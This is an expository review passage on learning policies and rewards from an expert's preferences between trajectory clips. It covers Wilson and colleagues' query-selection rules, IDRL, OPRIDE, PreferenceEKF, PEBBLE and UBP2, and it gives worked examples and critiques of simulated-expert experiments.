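In each query, the expert compares two short trajectories, or clips, that start from the same state. The learner picks that state and runs two policies from it in a simulator for K steps (10 in most tasks). The expert tends to prefer the clip that is closer to what the target policy would have done from that state.

The distance between two clips is the sum, over their steps, of

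‖s − s′‖ + ‖a − a′‖

where s and a are the state and action in one clip, s′ and a′ are those in the other, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The target policy may pick actions at random, so the distance d(τ, θ*) from a clip τ to the target policy θ* is an average over many runs of that policy. The expert's answer then follows the normal curve:

P(expert prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = Φ((d(τ₂, θ*) − d(τ₁, θ*)) / σ)

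Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ is the size of the expert's errors, which is 1 in the experiments.

For example, suppose a robot starts at position 0 on a line, each action is the distance it moves, and K is 2. The target policy moves the robot 0.5 to the right at each step, through positions 0, 0.5 and 1. In clip 1 the robot moves 0.5 to the right and then stops. In clip 2 it never moves.

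| Moment | Distance of clip 1 from the target | Distance of clip 2 from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Start (position + first action) | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0.5 |
| After one step (position + second action) | 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 |
| End (position) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2.5 |

Clip 1 is closer by 1.5, so the expert prefers it with probability Φ(1.5), or 93%.

### From answers to a policy

The learner knows the formula but not the target policy. It starts with a prior belief about the policy's parameters θ, which favours values near zero, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

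P(θ | answers) ∝ P(θ) × the product, over all answers, of P(answer | θ)

The result is the posterior, the learner's belief after seeing the answers. Suppose the learner considers only three policies for the robot on the line, assigns them equal probability, and then receives the answer that the expert prefers clip 1.

| Candidate policy | Belief before | Chance of this answer | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
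| Move 0.5 right at each step | 33% | 93% | 87% |
| Stay put | 33% | 7% | 6% |
| Move 0.5 left at each step | 33% | 7% | 6% |

The answer doesn't help the learner choose between staying put and moving left, because clip 2 is closer than clip 1 to both policies, and by the same amount.

The policies in the experiments have between 12 and 100 parameters. Each action has its own weights, and the policy picks an action with probability proportional to exp(x), where x is the weighted sum of the current state's features. The posterior over so many parameters has no simple formula, so the learner samples from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo.

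The method treats the posterior as a landscape whose valleys are the parameter values that best fit the prior and the answers. It places an imaginary ball at the current parameters, pushes it in a random direction, and calculates where it would roll in a short time. That position becomes the next proposed sample, which an accept-or-reject test screens to correct for errors in the calculation. After many pushes, the share of samples in each region roughly matches that region's posterior probability. Because the ball follows the slope, it reaches good regions faster than a method that takes random steps.

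To find the slope, the learner needs to know how a small change in each parameter would change the policy's distance from the clips the expert has seen. It runs the candidate policy several times from each query's start state and checks which actions went with a shorter distance. (The printed formula for this step has a minus sign that is inconsistent with the definition of distance and is probably a misprint.) Once it has many samples, the learner adopts the policy with the highest posterior probability.

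The learner runs the simulator repeatedly to estimate the slope, so Wirth and colleagues' remark that this sampling needs no new trajectories is true only of the real environment. Wilson and colleagues report the number of queries but not the number of simulator runs.

### Choosing the next query

The learner has to construct each trajectory query by picking a start state and two policies, which it can do in infinitely many ways. In many other problems where a learner chooses its own questions, the possible questions already exist. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) describes two common arrangements. The learner either picks from a fixed set of unlabelled examples or receives examples one at a time and decides whether to ask about each. A spam filter, for instance, can ask about incoming messages.

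Most of those choices may be poor, because two arbitrary policies often behave almost alike. If the clips' distances from the target differ by 0.1, the expert picks the closer clip 54% of the time, and the answer carries at most 0.005 bits of information. If they differ by 2, the expert picks the closer one 98% of the time, and the answer carries at most 0.84 bits, about 180 times as much.

Wilson and colleagues test two rules for choosing queries. With Query by Disagreement, the learner looks for two plausible policies that behave differently:

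1. It draws a start state from a list or range that the designer has supplied.
2. It draws two policies from the posterior.
3. It runs both policies several times in the simulator and averages the distance between their clips.
4. If the average is above 1.645, it shows the expert one clip from each policy. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.

The threshold is set using the normal curve so that, if the target policy would have produced exactly one of two clips that far apart, the expert would prefer that clip 95% of the time. If the learner fails to find such a pair after a set number of attempts, it uses the pair that was farthest apart. The rule also spares the expert from judging clips that look nearly the same, which people find difficult.

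With Expected Belief Change, the learner generates a set of candidate queries and picks the one it expects to change its beliefs most. For each of the two possible answers to a query, it adds up how much each policy's probability would change. It then averages the two totals, weighting each by how likely that answer is.

The two rules can lead to different choices. The table shows the possible queries for the robot on the line if the learner still assigns equal probability to its three candidate policies.

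| Policies that make the clips | Distance between the clips | Expected belief change |
|---|---|---|
| Move right, stay put | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| Move left, stay put | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| Move right, move left | 5 | 0.67 |

Moving right and moving left give the most different clips, but staying put is exactly halfway between them, so the expert would choose between them at random if staying put were the target policy. The expert can reliably compare moving right with staying put whichever policy is the target, so a learner using Expected Belief Change prefers that pair, or the equivalent pair of moving left and staying put. All three pairs pass the threshold for Query by Disagreement, so a learner using that rule asks about whichever pair it draws first.

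### Results on four tasks

Wilson and colleagues tried the method on four standard problems. For each, they designed a near-optimal target policy by hand and gave it to the expert. Each problem also has a reward, which they used to score the learned policies but never showed to the learner. For comparison, a third learner picked its queries at random, drawing a start state from the same distribution and two policies from the prior, and ignoring all earlier answers.

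| Task | Parameters | Steps per clip | Benefit of choosing queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: swing a two-link robot up into a handstand | 12 | 10 | Small: 25 random queries were enough |
| Mountain Car: drive an underpowered car out of a valley | 16 | 10 | Large: 50 chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones |
| Cart-Pole: balance a pole on a cart and keep the cart near the middle | 12 | 10 or 20 | Large |
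| Bicycle: keep a bicycle upright for 30,000 steps | 100 | 300 | Small |

The learner found the target policy in all four tasks, even with random queries. In Mountain Car, Expected Belief Change selected the 50 queries. At ten seconds per query, a person would need about eight minutes to answer these 50 and almost an hour and a half to answer 500.

Random queries did badly in Mountain Car and Cart-Pole because large regions of the parameter space produce nearly identical behaviour. The expert kept seeing clips that were hard to tell apart, and later queries resembled earlier ones. Both rules avoid this by looking for queries that would change the learner's beliefs or separate the policies that are still plausible.

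In Acrobot, there was little room left for improvement. Twenty-five answers contain at most 25 bits, about two for each of the 12 parameters, so a rough estimate of the parameters must have been enough.

Bicycle is a less natural case. In most positions the bicycle is already falling and no policy can save it, so every policy produces much the same clip. Wilson and colleagues therefore had the learner start every query from a nearly balanced position, where good and bad policies are easy to distinguish and good ones are not rare. This removed most of the useless queries before either rule could, so the small benefit in this task is weak evidence that the choice of queries matters little for larger policies.

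Expected Belief Change did slightly better than Query by Disagreement in every task except Bicycle, but it took about ten times as long to compute. The extra computation may be worthwhile when a person is answering, as long as they don't have to wait for the next question.

The paper is inconsistent about two details. Each average comes from 20 runs according to the text but 50 according to the caption of the results figure, and the clip length for Cart-Pole is 10 steps in the text but 20 in the caption. Random error in the averages would be about 1.6 times larger with 20 runs than with 50. The larger error would hardly matter for a tenfold difference like the one in Mountain Car, but it makes the slight advantage of Expected Belief Change less certain.

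The comparison also omits a learner that draws two policies from the posterior and asks about them without any further test. Because the random learner draws its policies from the prior and both rules draw theirs from the posterior, the experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from using past answers and how much from the rules themselves.

### An expert who fits the model exactly

The simulated expert uses the same distance, normal curve and error size that the learner assumes, so the experiments show that the learner's calculations work when its assumptions hold. This is a sensible first test, but it gives almost no evidence of how well the method would work with people. Christiano and colleagues made this criticism in 2017, when they ran their own experiments with feedback from non-expert users. They also considered it unclear whether the method could handle complex tasks. Later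 work often has the same limitation. *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, an undated set of slides, notes that research on preference-based learning has mostly relied on simulated users.

A harder test was possible even without people. Every task has a hidden reward, so the simulated expert could have preferred the clip with more total reward while the learner still assumed it judged by distance. This would have shown how much the method depends on a correct model of the expert.

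The distance is the least realistic part of that model. Wirth and colleagues object that defining a meaningful distance requires a lot of knowledge about the task, and that straight-line distance is hard to use when the state has many dimensions. The distance also depends on the units. If the designer records a car's position in centimetres instead of metres, differences in position count 100 times as much relative to differences in speed, and the expert may prefer the other clip.

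Another problem is that the simulated expert's error doesn't grow with the length of the clips, but the differences in distance add up at every step. Suppose one clip is 0.01 closer to the target at each step. Over 10 steps the total difference is 0.1, and the expert picks the closer clip 54% of the time. Over 300 steps the difference is 3, and the expert picks it 99.9% of the time. A person who can't see such a small difference in a short clip may not see it in a long one either. Wilson and colleagues think the long clips are one reason random queries did so well in Bicycle, and this part of the result may not carry over to people.

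The learner also has help that many applications can't provide. It can start the simulator in any state, and the designer has told it which states are worth starting from. Choosing those states is easy in the four tasks, because a state consists of two to four numbers and the designer can set a range for each. Christiano and colleagues point out that in an environment with many dimensions, the agent could usually never reach a randomly chosen state, and a good policy stays within a small part of the space.

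### Learning a target policy or a reward

Because the expert judges clips by their distance from the target policy, it penalizes any departure from that policy, including improvements. Suppose the goal is for the robot on the line to travel as far right as possible. A clip in which it moves 1 at each step takes it twice as far as the target policy. But that clip's distance from the target is 2.5, the same as for the clip in which the robot never moves, so the expert would choose between them at random. The expert would have a 93% probability of preferring the clip in which the robot moves 0.5 and stops to the one in which it moves 1 at each step.

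More answers therefore bring the learner closer to the target policy but do not train it to outperform that policy. This was not a problem in the experiments, since the target policies were near-optimal. In practice, the designer may not have a good target policy, which is a common reason for using reinforcement learning.

A learner that estimates a reward can do better than any behaviour the expert had in mind. If it infers from the expert's answers that distance travelled is what counts, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find the faster policy. In *CRED* (2026), a recent example of this approach, the learner estimates the weights of a reward from comparisons of trajectories and then optimizes behaviour for that reward.

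Wirth and colleagues list other advantages of learning a reward. The learner can evaluate new trajectories without asking the expert again, and it can use the reward in an environment with different transitions, where the old policy might fail. The reward still has to be right about outcomes that were rare in the first environment. Learning a policy directly, however, lets the learner skip the reinforcement learning stage, which adds its own errors and needs many more episodes.

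A learner can also search for a policy directly, without a target or a distance. Wirth and colleagues describe another method in which the learner keeps a set of policies, runs them in pairs, and ranks them by how often the expert prefers their trajectories. A policy can then rank highest by being better than anything the expert expected. However, the learner can't reuse answers about one pair of policies to judge another, so it needs many more answers.

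### Whole demonstrations instead of clips

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), had the expert judge whole demonstrations by a robot. They were interested in swarms of small robots, for which an accurate simulator is rarely available and nobody knows in advance what each robot should do to make the swarm behave well. The expert therefore has no target policy but can still say which of two results is better.

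In this method, the robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against earlier demonstrations. The robot groups similar sensor and motor readings and describes each demonstration by the share of time spent in each group. It then finds a weight for each group so that demonstrations the expert ranked higher get higher scores. Finally, it tries variations of its best policy, scores them itself with a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour, and demonstrates the most promising one.

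The expert was again a program. In a maze, it preferred the demonstration in which the robot came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Each demonstration lasted 2,000 steps. The robot first reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's preferences without learning a score from them. In a task where two robots had to explore an area while staying close together, the learned score made the search about ten times faster.

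Using fewer demonstrations required more episodes. Between demonstrations in the maze, the robot tried ten rounds of seven variations, so 39 demonstrations required more than 2,500 episodes. The expert would also have to do more than watch 39 demonstrations, since ranking them two at a time would generally take about 150 comparisons.

Wilson and colleagues objected that the expert has to judge long trajectories and compare how often policies visit different states. The second objection is not quite fair, since the expert only has to rank the behaviour, and the robot uses the visit frequencies in its own calculations. But the length of the trajectories is a real drawback, and Akrour and colleagues themselves suggested that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of a demonstration.

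In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had a simulated expert compare each new Mountain Car trajectory with the best one so far. The learner chose each new policy to maximize the expected quality of the better of the two trajectories. After about 15 trajectories, it matched a method that had received an expert demonstration at the start.

Each of those trajectories could last 1,000 steps, so the expert had up to 15,000 steps to watch. The 50 chosen queries of Wilson and colleagues contained 1,000 steps in total. The number of queries can therefore be a poor guide to the expert's time. Christiano and colleagues, who also used short clips, collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but estimated that this took less than ten times as much human time. The step counts don't show whether *APRIL* or Wilson and colleagues' method is better, because the two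 studies used different kinds of policy and different measures of success, and the expert in *APRIL* made no mistakes.

Short clips take less time to watch but can require more knowledge of the task. In Mountain Car, the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car first has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. In a ten-step clip, the right behaviour may be to drive away from the goal, and a person who doesn't know this will prefer the wrong clip. A person watching a whole run only has to see whether the car reaches the top. The simulated expert didn't have this difficulty with short clips, because it could compare each one with a policy that already solved the task.

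## Later experiments with simulated experts: which questions are worth asking

Wilson and colleagues' learner searched directly for a policy and used two rules, Query by Disagreement and Expected Belief Change, to choose questions that would narrow the search. A learner that estimates a reward can either try to make its reward model accurate everywhere or ask only about rewards that affect which policy is best. Researchers have compared these two approaches mostly with simulated experts, which answer according to a reward hidden from the learner.

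### Two questions worth one bit each

Suppose the agent in the three-outcome example knows that action a leads to s1 60% of the time and that action b is worth 1. It is unsure about two things:

- The rewards of s1 and s3 are either 2 and 0 or 0 and 2, with equal probability. Action a is worth 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.
- A third action, c, always leads to a new outcome, s4, which is worth either −1 or −10, with equal probability.

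An expert who never errs can settle either point with one answer, by comparing s1 with s3 or by comparing s4 with an outcome the agent knows is worth −5. Each answer gives the agent one bit of information, which halves its uncertainty about the reward.

Before it asks anything, the agent expects a value of 1 from either a or b. If it asks about s1 and s3, it can choose a if a is worth 1.2 and choose b otherwise, which raises its expected value to 1.1. If it asks about s4, its expected value stays at 1, because c is a bad choice whether it is worth −1 or −10.

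A learner that chooses questions by how many bits of information they give about the reward ranks the questions about s1 and s4 equally. One that tries to reduce the variance of its reward estimates asks about s4 first, because the variance is 20.25 for s4 and 1 for s1.

The answer about s4 can become useful if the environment changes. Suppose b starts to lead to s4 5% of the time. b is then worth 0.9 if s4 is worth −1, and 0.45 if s4 is worth −10. If a is worth 0.8, the agent should choose b in the first case and a in the second, so it needs to know the value of s4. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) make the main argument for asking only about the best policy. They acknowledge that their method assumes a single environment and may not produce the best reward model for use in others.

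### Rules for reducing uncertainty about the reward

The usual rules start from several reward models that all fit the answers so far. Let p_m be the probability that model m gives to the expert preferring the first of two clips, and let p̄ be the average over all the models. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p, in bits, is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

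The learner then picks the query with the highest score on one of these measures:

- entropy: H(p̄);
- disagreement: the average of (p_m − p̄)² over the models;
- expected information about the reward: H(p̄) minus the average of H(p_m).

The table shows the scores for four queries when the learner has two models.

| Predictions of the two models | Entropy | Disagreement | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
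| 50% and 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% and 70% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 60% and 100% | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 10% and 90% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Entropy gives the first query the top score, although the answer can't help the learner choose between the models. Under both models, the clips are equally good and each answer has a 50% chance. Disagreement avoids this mistake but gives the second and third queries the same score. The third carries twice as much information, because a single unexpected answer would rule out one of its models.

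*Asking Smarter Questions* finds gaps in the reward model in another way. It starts from demonstrations, identifies which reward features they leave undetermined, and chooses queries about those features.

None of these measures accounts for what the agent can do with the answer. In the example with two unknowns, all three score the questions about s1 and s4 equally.

### A rule for finding the best policy

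Lindner and colleagues considered choosing the query that carries the most information about which policy is best. This has two drawbacks. The learner would have to keep track of a probability for every policy, and it would spend queries on telling apart policies that are almost equally good. They therefore look at differences in value. Their method, IDRL, chooses each query as follows:

1. The learner draws several reward functions from its current beliefs and finds a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
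2. It picks the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in value, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain.
3. It picks the query whose answer carries the most information about that difference.

The first step excludes s4 in the earlier example. Action c is not the best choice under any reward the agent considers possible, so it never becomes a candidate. If it did, the difference between a and c would be the most uncertain, and the learner would ask about s4.

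Lindner and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot that collects food for a person and can ask the person to rate each item. The robot has time for only four moves. Both routes that might be best pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn, which takes two queries instead of four.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot's beliefs about the four items' rewards are independent, with a variance of 4 for the apple and 1 for the corn. Suppose also that a rating reveals an item's reward exactly. Both routes collect the cherry, but one also collects the apple and the other collects the corn. The difference in value between the routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, so its variance is 4 + 1 = 5.

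| Item to ask about | Variance of its reward | Variance left in the difference between routes |
|---|---|---|
| Pear | 16 | 5 |
| Cherry | 9 | 5 |
| Apple | 4 | 1 |
| Corn | 1 | 4 |

A learner that wants an accurate reward model asks about the pear first. IDRL asks about the apple.

### How much policy information saves

Lindner and colleagues report their largest gains on a task in which a simulated robot must move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The expert rated clips of behaviour, and each learner had 20 queries. The table shows how far the final policy's value fell short of that of a policy trained on the true reward.

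| How the learner chose its queries | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, new candidate policies before every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions for their information about the reward worked no better than choosing them at random. IDRL produced much better policies, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. Its first questions were about clips near the starting point, and later ones were about other places as its policy improved. The other learners' questions were spread over the whole corridor.

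Lindner and colleagues designed the corridor task because the reward in the standard tasks was too easy for this kind of reward model to learn. The task suits IDRL, their method, because many of the places the robot can reach matter little to the best policy. In a driving simulator, where the expert compared trajectories, IDRL was only slightly better than a learner that sought information about the reward.

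They also tested a version with neural networks on eight standard robot tasks, using 1,400 comparisons of clips. It learned faster on average, but the results varied by task. It was clearly better at making a one-legged robot hop, about equal for a two-legged walker, and worse than random queries for a running robot called HalfCheetah. It also took about four times as long to run, roughly 80 hours instead of 20. The extra time is reasonable if the expert's time is scarce, but the method also needs easy access to the environment.

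### Ten queries on recorded behaviour

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent cannot act during training and has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The agent asks an expert to compare 50-step clips from these trajectories, then learns a policy from the recordings.

Their learner fits several reward models and trains a value function for each, which estimates how much reward can follow from a given situation. If V_i and V_j are two of these value functions, the learner asks about the pair of clips that maximizes

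|(V_i(τ₁) − V_j(τ₁)) − (V_i(τ₂) − V_j(τ₂))|

Suppose V_i gives the two clips values of 5 and 2, and V_j gives them 3 and 4. The score is |2 − (−2)| = 4, and the expert's answer will favour one value function over the other. If V_j instead gave them 3 and 0, the two functions would still differ by 2 on each clip, but the score would be 0. Both would predict the same winner by the same margin, so the expert's answer couldn't separate them.

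Yang and colleagues compared OPRIDE with four other methods, using 10 queries per task: IDRL, a learner that chose queries by disagreement, and two versions of a reward model called Preference Transformer. Scores are normalized so that an expert policy gets about 100. On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, OPRIDE averaged 67.3, IDRL 57.0, and the other three between 25 and 31. (The paper prints OPRIDE's average as 65.3, but its ten scores average 67.3.) On six maze tasks, OPRIDE averaged 56.8, IDRL 52.8, and the disagreement learner 27.1.

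Yang and colleagues contrast their method with IDRL, which they describe as seeking information about the reward. The 2021 IDRL paper doesn't support this description, since IDRL chooses queries for what they reveal about differences between policies. The two methods that did best on average therefore both seek information about the policy.

OPRIDE also changes how the agent learns from the answers. It gives less weight to future rewards where its value functions disagree, so that the agent doesn't pursue rewards that the model has overestimated. A second experiment on seven Meta-World tasks keeps this learning method fixed and changes only the queries.

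| How the learner chose its 10 queries | Average score | Inserting a peg | Sweeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.1 | 13.8 | 28.7 |
| Disagreement | 56.8 | 9.7 | 18.2 |
| OPRIDE's rule | 83.5 | 79.0 | 78.5 |

This is the clearest evidence for policy information among the 2026 experiments, although nearly two thirds of the gain over random queries comes from the two tasks shown separately. The adjustment to future rewards also matters. Random queries with the adjustment scored 58.1, compared with 45.8 for Preference Transformer without it, so the adjustment may explain part of OPRIDE's lead over IDRL.

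Scores in offline learning can also be high for reasons unrelated to the expert. Yang and colleagues trained the same algorithm with every reward set to zero. On a pushing task it scored 57.5, almost the same as OPRIDE's 59.1 and well above IDRL's 30.7. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so an agent can do well without any useful reward if the recordings are good enough. The expert's answers made a large difference on the sweeping task, where OPRIDE scored 78.5 and the zero-reward agent scored 29.0.

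### Better reward models, similar policies

The formula for expected information needs many plausible reward models, and training a separate neural network for each is slow. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* introduces a faster method, PreferenceEKF:

1. It trains one network on eight answered queries and records how the weights change.
2. It finds the 200 directions that best summarize those changes. From then on the learner adjusts the network only along these directions, although the network has more than 4,000 weights.
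3. It keeps a Gaussian belief about the best position along each direction, and updates the belief after every answer with an extended Kalman filter. This standard method treats the curved Bradley–Terry formula as a straight line near the current estimate.
4. It draws 100 positions from the belief, which give 100 reward models, and uses them to find the query with the most expected information about the reward.

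The tests covered 12 tasks with recorded behaviour, including walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. After the eight initial answers, each learner made 60 queries, and the simulated expert gave the wrong answer 5–15% of the time. The four baselines represented uncertainty in different ways: an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation, and random sampling of the network's last layer.

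The main measure was how quickly each learner learned to predict the expert's answers to new queries. On a normalized scale, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, 0.21 higher than the Laplace approximation and 0.25 higher than dropout. Its 0.01 lead over last-layer sampling could be due to chance. PreferenceEKF ran about five times faster than the ensemble, and took 12 minutes compared with 13 hours for last-layer sampling.

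Choosing the queries contributed little to this result. PreferenceEKF scored 0.01 higher with chosen queries than with random ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The ensemble scored 0.12 higher with chosen queries. When PreferenceEKF chose queries by disagreement or entropy instead, it scored no higher than with random ones.

The differences in prediction also didn't lead to different results when the researchers used the reward models to train policies. All the methods produced policies of similar quality, equal to or slightly worse than one trained on the true reward. A learner can therefore become better at predicting the expert without finding a better policy. This fits the example with s4, but the recordings may also have limited how much a better reward model could help.

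### Asking only about behaviour the agent can show

An agent can't ask about s4 until it has reached s4 or can simulate it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref* that an agent starting with random actions visits few states and does nothing coherent, so its clips look alike and the expert can't convey much by comparing them. It hardly matters which of these clips the learner chooses.

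One remedy is to explore before asking. PEBBLE, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues tested, first gives the agent a made-up reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. PEBBLE starts to query the expert once the agent has a varied record of behavior.

Another remedy is to base exploration on the questions that are still open. In dueling posterior sampling (2020), the agent draws two sets of rewards and transitions from its beliefs, finds the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks the expert which run was better. In the example with two unknowns, it would run a and b but never c, so it would never ask about s4. But half the time both draws would favour the same action, so it would waste half its questions.

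RUNE, from 2022, adds a bonus to the estimated reward wherever the reward models disagree. This leads the agent to try behaviour that it can't yet evaluate, which it can then ask about. The bonus is a form of optimism about the reward, and a large enough one would also make s4 attractive for a while.

*SENIOR* (2025) combines a rule for choosing queries with exploration guided by the expert's preferences. On a door-locking task for a robot arm, it succeeded almost every time after 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

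*UBP2* adds planning. The agent learns a model of the transitions and uses it to imagine many sequences of actions before each step. It scores each imagined sequence of H steps by

the sum over steps of γ^t × (r + λ_r u_r + λ_d u_d), plus γ^H × (q + λ_q u_q)

where r is the estimated reward of a step and q is the estimated value of what follows the sequence. The u terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the transitions and the value, the λ terms set how much each uncertainty counts, and γ is the discount factor. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

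The agent uses the imagined sequences only to decide where to go. The expert still compares clips of behaviour that the agent has carried out. The agent chooses pairs of clips from its whole record, picking those that combine high estimated reward with high uncertainty about the reward. This takes less computation than estimating how much each comparison would reveal about the best policy, and it can serve as a substitute because an agent rarely needs to know more about behaviour it already expects to be bad.

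The tests used ten Meta-World tasks, a million steps of experience and the query budgets usual in earlier studies. Those budgets can be large. Lee and colleagues, whom *UBP2* cites for them, allowed 10,000 or 20,000 queries on such tasks. Averaged over all of training, UBP2 succeeded in 76.1% of attempts, compared with 60.8% for RUNE, 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net (another earlier method) and 62.6% for a version of UBP2 that made no use of uncertainty. Because the average includes early attempts, it reflects how fast a method learns as well as how good its final policy is.

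The next table shows what happened when the researchers switched off parts of the method.

| Part switched off | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
| Bonus for uncertain rewards | 75.5% |
| Bonus for uncertain values | 74.3% |
| Bonus for uncertain transitions | 69.8% |
| Choice of queries | 69.3% |
| All four | 62.6% |

The choice of queries and the exploration of unfamiliar transitions mattered most. Exploring where the reward is uncertain added almost nothing once the other parts were in place. Most versions had five runs per task, so the smaller differences could be chance. Choosing queries badly can be much worse than these averages suggest. On a door-opening task, the full method averaged 70.7%, while an agent that chose its queries by entropy averaged 0.1%.

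Lee and colleagues got better results with the simple rules. On a four-legged walking task, choosing queries by disagreement or entropy beat choosing them at random, but choosing the most varied clips did not. Their agent kept acting as it learned and could ask 1,000 or 2,000 questions. As its policy improved, its record filled with behaviour close to what it might adopt, so choosing questions by uncertainty alone probably produced relevant ones more often than it would have with a fixed set of recordings.

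### What the hidden reward makes possible

All these comparisons depend on the true reward, which the experimenter can check but the agent learning from answers can't. Lee and colleagues divide the true reward that this agent's final policy earns by what an agent trained on the true reward earns. A ratio of 0.8 means that the agent that learned from answers earned 80% as much as the one that learned from rewards.

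A program also answers instantly and at no cost, so Lee and colleagues could repeat each experiment ten times and change one feature of the expert at a time. Doing this with people would be very expensive. Because the true reward was known, they could also plot the learned reward against it, and they found the two reasonably well aligned.

Experimenters can use the same score to tune their algorithms, which a user with no reward function couldn't do. Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of every algorithm separately for each environment, and *UBP2* does the same for the length of its plans. This normally means trying several settings and keeping the one that earns the most true reward. A user would have to ask the expert to judge each attempt, and published query counts don't include those questions.

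### Experts with built-in errors

Early experiments mostly used an expert who always preferred the clip with more reward. Lee and colleagues replaced it with a program that can make several kinds of error. For clips of H steps, it prefers the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))), where R = the sum over steps of γ^(H−t) × r_t

A large β makes the expert consistent, and a γ below 1 makes it short-sighted, so that the end of the clip counts most. They tested these variations one at a time:

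- Random errors: β is 1, so the expert follows the Bradley–Terry model.
- Mistakes: the expert gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however easy the question.
- Short-sightedness: γ is 0.9.
- Skipping: the expert declines to answer if both clips are poor, meaning that each earns less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a clip of that length.
- Ties: the expert calls the clips equal if their rewards differ by less than the same amount.

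This is severe short-sightedness, since the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it walks. In one clip it walks for 40 steps and then falls, and in the other it lies on the ground for 40 steps and then walks for 10. The first clip has four times as much reward, but the short-sighted expert gives it a score of 3.4 and the second clip 6.5.

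Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both learned fairly efficiently from experts who skipped questions or declared ties. On the four-legged task, these experts were even more useful than the perfect one, perhaps because a perfect expert has to name a winner even when the difference is trivial. Both methods often did badly when the expert could give wrong answers. Softening the labels, a common way to make a model less sensitive to errors, helped only marginally.

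Later tests use higher error rates. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reverses 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers and calls these rates realistic in light of earlier work. The table shows how much information is lost in principle at such error rates, for questions that would otherwise carry one bit.

| Wrong answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to a perfect expert |
|---|---|---|
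| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times as many |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 times |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 times |

These figures assume that the learner knows how the expert errs. Wrongly assuming the Bradley–Terry model creates a further problem. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that mistakes made at a fixed rate, unlike Bradley–Terry errors, affect easy and hard comparisons alike and produce answers that no reward function can explain.

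For example, suppose s1 is better than s2, s2 is better than s3, and the expert is right 90% of the time about every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 90% corresponds to a reward difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. The gaps from s1 to s2 and from s2 to s3 would then each be 2.2, so the gap from s1 to s3 would be 4.4. But the expert's answers about s1 and s3 imply that this gap is also 2.2. The learner has to compromise, and it can't tell large gaps from small ones.

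### Errors on the most informative questions

Some methods try to detect wrong answers and discard them. A leading example, *RIME* (2024), was designed for mistakes that are equally likely on every question. People probably err more on some questions than on others, so Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with experts whose errors depend on the clips. One expert errs more when the clips are similar, another when the robot's joints apply very different amounts of force in the two clips, and a third on the pairs that the reward model separates least clearly. The overall error rate ranged from 10% to 40%.

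RIME's performance dropped sharply in some of these settings, and methods with no filter did better in most of them. On a two-legged walking task, however, RIME's filter detected errors linked to joint forces more easily than errors spread at random.

These findings affect the choice of queries because disagreement and entropy both favor pairs that the learner's reward models can't separate. If the expert errs most on those pairs, a learner that uses either criterion collects more wrong answers than one that asks at random. Expected information partly corrects for this by assigning no value to questions whose two answers are equally likely under every model, but only if the models include the kind of error the expert makes.

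Li and colleagues' simulated experts mislead the learner much more than a confused person would. Their third expert always gives the wrong answer on the pairs closest to the reward model's boundary, while someone who couldn't tell two clips apart would still be right about half the time.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the errors from *B-Pref* to an expert who judges one clip at a time as good or bad. Here too, the program computes a score from a formula and then distorts it. None of these tests can show whether people judge behaviour by adding up a fixed reward. In the PreferenceEKF experiments, when crowd workers' answers replaced the simulated ones, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones.

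## Experiments with human experts

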